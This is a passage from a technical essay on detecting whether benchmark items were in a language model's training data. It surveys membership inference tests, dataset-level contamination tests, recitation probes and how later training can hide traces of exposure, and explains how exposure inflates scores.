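- True-positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) > τ, given that x was in the training data]
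- False-positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) > τ, given that x was not in the training data]

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test can have a good AUC and still identify no single member with confidence. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure. It suits a builder who wants to show that an item is contaminated, but a builder who wants to declare an item clean needs a high true-positive rate, because a negative result from a test that misses most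 members is very weak evidence.

### The scores and the access they need

Most tests start from log-probabilities. For a text of n tokens, let ℓₜ be the log-probability that the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. The table shows three common scores, each defined so that a higher value suggests the text was in the training data.

| Score | Formula | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
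| Loss score | (1/n) Σ ℓₜ | Log-probabilities for every token of the text |
| Min-K% | The mean of the lowest K% of the ℓₜ | The same |
| Reference ratio | (1/n) Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜʳᵉᶠ) | The same, plus log-probabilities from a second model trained without the text |

For an invented text of five tokens with log-probabilities of −1, −2, −0.5, −6 and −0.5, the loss score is their average, −2. Min-K% with K = 20 uses only the least likely 20% of the tokens, here one token, and gives −6. If the reference model's average for the same text is −2.3, the reference ratio is 0.3.

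The loss score mostly measures how predictable a text is. A stock sentence such as "The figures are seasonally adjusted" scores high in any competent model, whether or not that exact document was in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed Min-K%, based on the hypothesis that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a seen text contains fewer of them. The reference ratio deals with predictability more directly, by subtracting the text's score under a second model that was not trained on it but for which it is about equally hard to predict.

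A tester cannot compute any of the three scores from an API that returns only text. Some providers return limited probabilities for the words their model generates, but the scores need probabilities for words that the tester supplies. The remaining tests use only the model's answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave a model the start of a document, sampled many continuations and measured how much of the real ending they reproduced. Variants of this test reached AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on a set of Wikipedia passages, and the researchers found newer models such as GPT-4o harder to test.

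*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compares four text-only tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.57 on passages of about 500 characters from scientific papers and Wikipedia. In one test, the model has to pick the original passage from a list that also contains three paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked correctly for 92% of the older papers, which the researchers presumed were in its training data, but also for 82% of papers published after its cutoff date. Apparently, a capable model can often tell an original from a paraphrase without having trained on either.

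Open weights solve the access problem, but a tester still needs two other things. To set a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, the tester needs texts that resemble the item and are known to be absent from the training data. To calculate the reference ratio, the tester needs a model trained without the item. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several existing models as references in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and most worked poorly. An ideal reference model has training data that is similar to the target's but barely overlaps with it, which is hard to find because developers collect many of the same web pages.

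### Tests that detected dates

Early results looked better than this because of how researchers chose their non-members. Shi and colleagues used 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and 394 pages created after 1 January 2023 as non-members. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models. But the two groups of pages also differ in the events, people and dates they mention, so a score can separate them without detecting whether a page was in the training data.

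Duan and colleagues removed that difference by testing the Pythia models, whose public training corpus comes with a held-out test portion. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and period. Five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters gave AUCs below 0.6 in every domain except code from GitHub. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of the reference test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

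*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) then compared published membership tests with blind baselines, which are simple classifiers that look only at the text and never use the model. The baselines beat the best published tests on all eight evaluation sets. On Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia set, the best test caught 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members to a single month greatly reduced the problem but did not quite remove it. For scientific papers from just before and just after a cutoff, the best test caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the blind baseline caught 2.7%.

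A benchmark builder could easily make the same mistake. If the builder of the chart item wrote new questions about 2026 labour data to serve as known non-members, the model might assign them lower probability only because the numbers and events are new. The older item would then look like a member by comparison.

### Stronger tests

Near-chance results could mean that the tests were weak or that training on a text once leaves little trace to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with LiRA, a test that takes much more computation. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that each text is in the training data of some models but not others. The tester then compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses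 of both groups.

The team trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When they trained each model on its data only once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model of 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Halving the dataset and training on it twice raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 to 0.744.

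Better tests detect more of the training documents, and a single exposure leaves a trace in the model. But LiRA requires training models like the target on data like the target's, which an outsider cannot do.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. It used OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3 with about a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and released the data, their order and the model's state between the two stages. Banaei and colleagues reran the mid-training stage in the official order, but replaced about 0.2% of the data slots with their own documents.

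They had arranged these documents in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how difficult they were for the model before mid-training. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data and which stayed out. Because members and non-members differed only by chance, the date problem disappeared. The Allen Institute's own run lacked the inserted documents but otherwise had the same data in the same order, so it could serve as the exact counterfactual.

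The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question site StackExchange. The researchers inserted each chosen document once. Before doing so, they searched OLMo 2's entire training data and replaced any candidate that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it.

Inserting a document into the training data made it slightly more probable under the model. Compared with the counterfactual, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average advantage was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, or about a 2% increase in each token's probability. This effect is far too consistent across thousands of pairs to be chance, but it is too small relative to the variation between documents to show reliably whether a single document was inserted, as the table shows. At this false-positive rate of 1%, random guessing would catch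 1% of members.

| Reference model | Score | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual | Reference ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Official run with the same data in another order | Reference ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 as it was before mid-training | Reference ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None | Best of seven scores | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| None | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
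| None | Loss score | 0.519 | 1.4% |

Without a reference model, every score stayed within 0.07 of chance, and testers can compute only these scores for most open-weight models. The more encouraging result in the second row came from a reference model with exactly the same data mix as the counterfactual. A tester could in principle retrain such a model from a published recipe, but a tester who has that data mix can search it for the document instead.

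Dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its own noise raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it further, to 31.4%. Without the noise correction, separate thresholds caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers. These gains depend heavily on the reference model. With the version of OLMo 2 from before mid-training as the reference, separate thresholds and the noise correction together caught only 2.6% of members.

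Much of the difficulty arose because documents that were never inserted also became more probable. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers. Papers that the researchers had held out gained 0.042 in log-probability per token on average, and inserted papers gained a further 0.023. A text may therefore become more probable simply because the developer trained on similar texts. For a benchmark item, these would likely be ordinary practice questions on the same topic.

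Repetition makes detection much easier. In a smaller set of papers, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two held-out papers determined the thresholds. But the trend suggests that a famous benchmark item, copied across dozens of repositories, would be easier to detect than a new one.

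Later training weakens the trace without removing it. Documents inserted early in mid-training kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Putting both models through the official post-training recipe left 89% of the average effect but lowered the AUC from 0.767 to 0.697.

This result comes from one small model at one stage of training, and larger models may retain more. Duan and colleagues found that AUCs tended to rise with model size, though Hayes and colleagues found that they did not rise steadily. Banaei and colleagues also tested only scores built from log-probabilities, so a method that uses the model's internal activity might do better. Still, their tests could not identify most documents, even with a better reference than any outsider has.

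### What a positive or negative result is worth

The probability that a flagged document is a member depends on how common members are among the documents tested, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose a tester uses the exact counterfactual and a single threshold to check 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. At a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flags about 4 members and 9 non-members, so more than two thirds of the flagged documents were not in the training data.

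The test is just as unhelpful to a builder who wants to show that items were not in the training data. The other 987 documents pass the test, but about 96 of them were in the training data. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a document was in the training data only from 10% to 9.7%. With the noise correction and separate thresholds, the chance after passing is still about 7%.

A builder could lower the threshold to catch more members and accept the loss of some clean items. As a rough guide, if the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.767, a threshold that catches 95% of members also flags about 73% of non-members. Starting from the same 1,000 documents, the builder would keep about 248, of which 5 were in the training data. A builder with items to spare might accept that, but the calculation assumes the exact counterfactual. With the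 best score that needs no reference, a threshold that catches 95% of members would flag about 92% of non-members.

### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

These calculations rely on error rates that Banaei and colleagues could measure because they controlled the training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure these rates for a commercial model. They are mainly concerned with evidence in court, but their argument also applies to benchmarks.

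The false-positive rate is the chance that the test would flag x if the developer had trained the model without x. To estimate it directly, a tester would have to train the model without x many times, which requires the rest of the training data, the training procedure and a very large budget. Testers therefore run the test on other texts that they know were not in the training data, and count how many it flags.

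Zhang and colleagues object that this does not measure the false-positive rate for x itself. In their example, a model trained without x gives it a loss of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and gives every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but it wrongly flags x half the time. The other texts may also differ from x in date or style, as with the Wikipedia pages.

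Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing a published text with unpublished versions of it can mislead, because publication also changes the rest of the web. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and news, but on none of the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne". The same problem could arise if a benchmark builder wrote two equally good versions of the chart question, published one at random and checked whether the model assigned it a higher probability. Forum posts about the published version could raise its probability even if the model's training data never included the benchmark.

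One reply is that this is hardly a false alarm for a benchmark builder, because a forum post that discusses the question probably gives away the answer, which is also contamination. The objection is much more serious for a copyright owner who has to prove that a developer copied a particular work than for someone who wants to know whether a score is trustworthy.

A benchmark builder can also tolerate more uncertainty than a court. Wrongly discarding a clean item wastes some work, so a test with an unknown false-positive rate may still be useful for identifying suspicious items. It cannot show that the remaining items are clean, because its true-positive rate is unknown for the same reason. Estimating that rate would require texts that were definitely in the model's training data and otherwise resemble the item. The texts a builder can be most confident were in the data, such as famous Wikipedia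 articles, usually have many copies online and are easier to detect than an obscure question.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. For the first, the document's owner draws a random string from a large set and hides it in the document before publishing, then later checks how the model ranks it against the strings that were not drawn. If there are 1,000 possible strings and the test requires the published one to rank in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, because the draw was random and a meaningless string is unlikely to influence other pages. The second, a statistical watermark in the wording, works on a similar principle. Both can show that a developer trained on the document, but a negative result does not rule it out, because a developer can remove a hidden string and keep the questions.

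The third is a model reproducing a long, unpredictable passage word for word from a short prompt. Researchers usually ask for about 50 tokens, more than the whole chart question contains.

### Models that complete deleted text

Recitation may not show that a document was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. A model of 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

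The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers looked up a random selection of these in the original data and found, for every one, near-copies that the deletion had missed. After a much stricter filter removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the completions remained. Those were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication on OLMo 2 1B and notes that many of the passages its model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

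Recitation is therefore strong evidence that the training data contained a text or a close copy of it, but it does not show which of the two was there. Most builders can ignore the difference, since a close copy of a test item compromises the test just as much. The difference matters more when a developer reports that a search found no match. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many garbled versions of a passage, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original passage word for word, although the garbled versions shared almost no long runs of tokens with the original. A dishonest developer could train on a test this way and still pass an n-gram check.

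### What counts as a member

A document can be absent from the training data even though some of its text is present. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training corpus, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), an earlier paper on machine learning in general, showed that membership tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. It concluded that a test may identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised without identifying which of them was in the data.

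Tests on language models can also miss a training text that has been lightly reworded. Duan and colleagues took texts that were in the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of texts that were not in the training data, two standard tests flagged between 2.3% and 8.2% of the reworded texts. The tests were therefore less likely to flag a reworded training text than an unseen text.

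These cases matter to a benchmark builder. If the labour market report was in the training data but the chart question was not, a perfect membership test would correctly show that the question was absent, but the item would still be contaminated. Testing the report as well would help, if the builder can find the version the developer might have used.

### Benchmark items are short

Most of these experiments used texts much longer than a benchmark item. The scientific papers in the main OLMo 2 results averaged nearly 9,000 tokens, and the StackExchange posts averaged about 800. The chart question, with its options and answer, is perhaps 40 tokens long.

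Short texts are harder to test because there are fewer tokens to average over. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of papers that had at least 4,096, the AUC was 0.587, even with the exact counterfactual. Scoring 4,096 tokens raised it to 0.726, and scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. Shi and colleagues also found longer passages easier to detect, although they used the Wikipedia pages split by date.

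The StackExchange posts were the shortest documents in the main OLMo 2 results but the easiest to detect, so length is not the only factor. These posts are often formulaic, and their scores varied less between posts. Benchmark items written to a template might share that advantage. But a test could use it only with a reference model close to the counterfactual and a supply of similar items known to be absent from the training data, and a builder working with someone else's model has neither. The scores cannot show whether the chart itself was in the training data, because they use only the probabilities of text tokens.

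## Testing whether a whole benchmark was in the training data

The best reply to the third premise is that a builder often doesn't need to know whether each particular item was in the training data. If a model trained on all 1,000 items of a benchmark, an effect too small to detect in any one item may be clear in the average. In the OLMo 2 experiment, for example, the effect of exposure was tiny but unmistakable across thousands of pairs of documents.

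A rough calculation shows how much pooling helps. Suppose the scores of exposed and unexposed items follow bell curves of equal width whose averages differ by d standard deviations. Averaging n independent scores leaves that difference unchanged but divides their standard deviation by √n. The AUC rises from Φ(d/√2) for one item to Φ(d√n/√2) for n items, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss score's AUC of 0.519 in the OLMo 2 experiment corresponds to a d of about 0.07. By this formula, the AUC would rise to 0.68 for 100 items and 0.93 for 1,000.

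The main difficulty is knowing what average to expect without exposure, which the formula does not give. A builder would need a second benchmark that is just as predictable and certainly absent from the training data. Three designs avoid the need for a second benchmark by running the model on the same items under altered conditions and using the result as the baseline.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

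A benchmark file lists its items in some order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The order has to be arbitrary, so that a model trained without the file has no reason to prefer it. The simple version has four steps:

1. Join all the items into one text in the published order and compute its log-probability.
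2. Shuffle the items and compute the log-probability again.
3. Repeat this for m shuffles and count how many (c) score higher than the published order.
4. Calculate p = (c + 1)/(m + 1). Without exposure, p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot go below 0.01, and much smaller values would take billions of runs. The published order must also score higher than nearly every shuffle, but a model may assign some orders a higher probability for unrelated reasons, such as similar items being side by side. The second version therefore splits the file into blocks of consecutive items and shuffles only within each block. For each block, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. The published order now only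 has to score consistently higher than the average shuffle.

To try this out, Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the data. The second version of the test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Every set that appeared ten or more times gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In slides on the same work, they report a detection rate of about 50% for sets that appeared two to four times and call detection at low counts a major open problem.

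This design is strong because its false-positive rate follows from the shuffling rather than from a comparison with other texts. That answers the objection that nobody can measure the rate for a commercial model, provided the published order is arbitrary. The order is often not arbitrary, and 14 of MMLU's 57 test files looked contaminated for models that could not have trained on them. Listing chart items by the year of the report would cause the same problem. Oren and colleagues urge builders to shuffle their items before publication and to announce that they have done so.

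The test also gave little evidence of contamination when run on four open-weight models and eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, was borderline after correcting for the number of tests. But a contaminated benchmark can still pass if it appeared only once in the training data, if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the training data included the source documents rather than the benchmark file. The test also needs log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which rules out most closed-weight models.

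### Checking whether other items help

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, drops the requirement about order. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the idea that a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset help a model predict the next one. A model that has never seen the chart benchmark can learn from one question that the next may begin with "In which year did". A model that trained on the benchmark has little left to learn from the example, and the example may disrupt the word sequences it memorised. The test works as follows:

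1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in item x.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of x and compute the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for all N items. The score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that the extra item made prediction worse.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from later ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9% compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These AUCs were calculated over whole datasets, not individual documents. About 100 items were enough for a stable score.

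The two groups differ in more than exposure, which weakens the comparison. Much of the training data was web text, code and scientific papers, while the later datasets were mainly benchmarks, books and news. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on each of ten datasets in turn, and the score for the chosen dataset rose above 90% every time.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, usually because their items had little in common with each other or resembled the training data. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

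Even a very high score on this test does not prove that the benchmark was in the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions they had left out. Training on cropped or otherwise altered questions raised it too. The test therefore cannot distinguish a leaked benchmark from a large supply of similar practice questions, which may be legitimate training material. A builder may still welcome this sensitivity, since semantic duplicates can also inflate benchmark scores.

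Low scores are hard to interpret for large models. A Llama-Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters scored high on several benchmarks, while one with 253 billion stayed below 20% on all of them. Zawalski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models rely less on memorisation. The test could also be less sensitive to exposure in larger models, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The test failed on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset. Heavy tuning for chat had made the model poor at continuing a text, so added context made its predictions worse whether or not it had seen the data.

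### Recording only whether the next token is right

CoDeC needs token probabilities too. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea to models that return only text. For each document in the dataset, the auditor does the following:

1. Find the three other documents in the dataset that share the most vocabulary with it, and take 100 tokens from each as context.
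2. Choose up to 16 positions where the preceding words also occur in the context, starting with the longest matches.
3. At each position, give the model the true text up to that point and record whether the next token it produces is correct.
4. Do the same with the context in front.
5. Record +1 if the context turned a wrong token into the right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed.

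The contamination score is the share of changes that were for the worse. In one example, adding context to a patent text that was in a model's training data corrected 2 tokens and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, it corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change, and these are the "tells" in the title. Choosing positions where the context overlaps with the document gives the same AUC as choosing at random, but needs only about a third as many calls. With 16 positions per document, an audit of 100 documents needs at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls to the model.

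On 11 base models (models without post-training) whose training data is known, the test had a mean AUC of 0.952 for whole datasets and 0.780 for single documents. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 89.3% of the datasets in the training data but only 17.3% of the documents. This shows that weak signals from single documents add up across a dataset. CoDeC, which uses the model's probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.961 on the same datasets, so doing without them lowered the AUC very little. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.732.

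An auditor has to set a threshold before knowing whether a dataset was in the training data, so Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model using only the other models. The test then detected 116 of 129 datasets that had been in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that had not. Six of the nine false alarms came from the collection of 2025 patents.

The researchers checked for the date problem with a blind baseline, which separated the two groups of datasets with an AUC of 0.718. To rule out such differences, they fine-tuned 14 models on random selections from 16 corpora, producing 56 test models. The AUC on these was 0.858. They also trained a small model on either GSM8K or MBPP. The dataset used for training scored above 0.5, and the other scored below 0.1. The score therefore follows exposure, but the lower AUC under random selection is a reason for some caution about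 the figure of 0.952.

### Results on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then audited five models through commercial APIs, for about $133 in total. They used school mathematics competition problems and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls that the models had probably not seen. The table shows some scores for the three models whose answers they could interpret.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
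|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Control: AIME 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Control: Reddit 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Almost every developer trains on Wikipedia, yet it scored close to the Reddit posts, and for DeepSeek V3 it scored lower than both controls. The 95% intervals extend roughly 0.05 to 0.15 either side of each score, so most of these differences mean little. MMLU has been online since 2020 but scored below the Reddit posts on all three models. An auditor who took the scores at face value would conclude that MMLU was less likely to be in the training data than posts written this year. The controls may also have been in the training data of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because their developers do not specify when those data end.

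The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were unusable. Without context, about 93% of their replies commented on the text or answered it instead of continuing it, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Opus scored a perfect 1.00 on MATH-500, but that score was based on three changes in a single document.

The test is weaker for more capable models, even when they do continue the text. Context can correct a prediction only if the model would have got it wrong without that context. Suppose an audit covers 1,600 positions. A model that predicts 60% of them correctly without context leaves 640 that context could correct. One that predicts 98% correctly leaves only 32, and context will seldom change a correct prediction to a wrong one. The score then depends on a few changes, whether the model memorised the text or is simply good at predicting it. This problem is worst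 for well-known benchmarks and ordinary prose. Lau and colleagues suggest concentrating on harder or rarer passages, which might restore some of the signal.

The method also depends on prefill, which lets a user write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. In an ordinary chat, the model responds to the user's text instead of continuing it. In one comparison, the correct token was the model's first choice at 73% of positions with prefill and at under 2% when the text came as a user's message. Lau and colleagues note that some providers have already withdrawn prefill for newer models. An auditor would need a different method for those models.

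### Quizzes and recitation

The Data Contamination Quiz tests a model without using its output probabilities or prefilling its response. The model has to pick the original item from a list that also contains four versions with some words changed, or choose none. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the tester first runs the quiz without the originals to find the positions a model avoids. The tester then puts the originals in those positions, where a correct choice is less likely to be accidental.

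Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, gave this quiz to four models with 100 sentences from Urban Dictionary. Estimated contamination was 57% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 11% to 17% for two Llama models, and zero for Qwen3-32B. Claude's higher estimate may partly reflect greater skill with slang, since capable models can often pick out an original they have never seen. Testing the models on sentences too new for any of them to have seen would help to separate skill from exposure. On automatic measures, all four models were about equally good at the actual task, defining the slang terms. In samples checked by hand, Claude did somewhat better than Llama 4 Scout, getting 70% of definitions right against 64% when the prompt gave only the term, and 100% against 90% when the prompt added an example sentence and identified the term as queer slang. Exposure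 or general ability could explain this difference.

Asking a model to recite an item can produce much stronger evidence. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a problem in open-source software, and developers long used it to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. One reason was that many tasks were faulty. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

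The other reason was contamination. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, and let it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone.

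These examples establish that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks or the public code behind them, but not how. The identifier contains the repository's name and the number of the proposed change, so Gemini could have learned the fix from GitHub without training on the benchmark file. This hardly matters for the score, since the official fix is the answer. OpenAI also describes a task whose tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's later history, which is direct evidence of how exposure can help. But OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks affected or estimate how many points of any score came from exposure.

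A benchmark that looks less contaminated may still be a poor measure of ability. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination, none with a complete fix. It has since withdrawn that advice, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### Training that hides the traces

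Developers train models further after any exposure to a benchmark, and this can weaken the evidence of exposure without removing the benefit to the score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model they fine-tuned only on other questions. They then tested whether ten detectors could tell the questions used in training from the other half.

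At first, several detectors worked fairly well. The loss score had an AUC of 0.755, but this fell to 0.613 after 64 steps of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions and was close to chance after 156 steps. The model's benchmark score barely fell. After 64 steps it was 45.6%, still 5 points above that of a clean model that had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common rule that limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. With clipping, the probabilities of answers to seen and unseen questions moved closer together. Without it, the AUC fell by about 2 points instead of 14. More fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so forgetting does not explain the effect.

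A developer can escape detection even without the extra step. When the researchers contaminated reasoning models in the last stage of training, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors did little better than chance. The training had made unseen questions more probable along with the seen ones, so there was almost no difference to detect.

These detectors test single questions, so the result does not directly apply to tests on a whole benchmark. CoDeC might work better in the last case, because it also responds when a model has learned the general pattern of a benchmark. Lau and colleagues found that post-training left their dataset-level AUC unchanged or higher for four of five models and lowered it from 0.910 to 0.859 for the fifth. But they looked for traces of pretraining in older models, which had mostly gone through fine-tuning and training on human preferences.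 The long reinforcement learning used to train current reasoning models could have a larger effect.

### From a suspect benchmark to a suspect item

A strong positive result on a sound test gives a builder good reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark and comparisons with models that show no such sign. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the benchmark was absent from the training data. The test can also come out negative because the model saw only one copy, the file was shuffled, the model is very capable, or it was trained further afterwards, and the builder usually cannot rule any of these out.

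A builder also cannot easily use a positive result to remove the exposed items and keep the rest. Recitation identifies the items that a model recites, but the others may be exposed too. The statistical tests get their power from pooling items, so they lose power when used to find individual ones. In the calculation above, splitting the 1,000 items into groups of ten would lower the AUC from 0.93 to 0.56. CoDeC has the further problem that exposure to some questions in a benchmark raises the score for questions the model never saw.

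## How exposure during training turns into a higher score

A builder who cannot find out which items a model has seen can still try to make that exposure worth less. Inflation is the product of two quantities:

Inflation = share of items exposed × accuracy gain on exposed items

The gain is the model's accuracy on the exposed items minus the accuracy it would have had on them without exposure. Suppose the training data included 100 of a benchmark's 500 items. The model answers 90 of these correctly but would have answered only 60 without exposure, so the gain is 30 percentage points. The 30 extra correct answers raise the score on the whole benchmark by 30/500, or 6 points. Once the items are public, the builder has almost no influence over how many of them are exposed. But if changing the items cut the gain to 10 points, exposure of the same number of items would raise the score by only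 2 points.

The formula holds only if exposure to some items doesn't raise scores on the rest. When it does, as with the semantic duplicates that raised scores across a whole benchmark, inflation also includes the share of unexposed items multiplied by the gain on those items. A model that would get 95% of the exposed items right without exposure can gain at most 5 percentage points on them, so exposure can raise scores most on items the model would otherwise get wrong.

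A model can memorise test answers and still score almost no higher. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled items from a sentiment test, and held back other items for comparison. With 100 copies of the test items among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, the model filled in the right label 15 points more often for items it had seen than for the held-back items, which was their measure of memorisation. After they fine-tuned the model on the task, its accuracy was less than 1 point higher on the items it had seen.

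### Copies, model size and the amount of other data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured the gain directly. They trained models from scratch on web text, inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions a set number of times, and kept 10,000 questions out of the training data. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio).

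| Parameters | Questions never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
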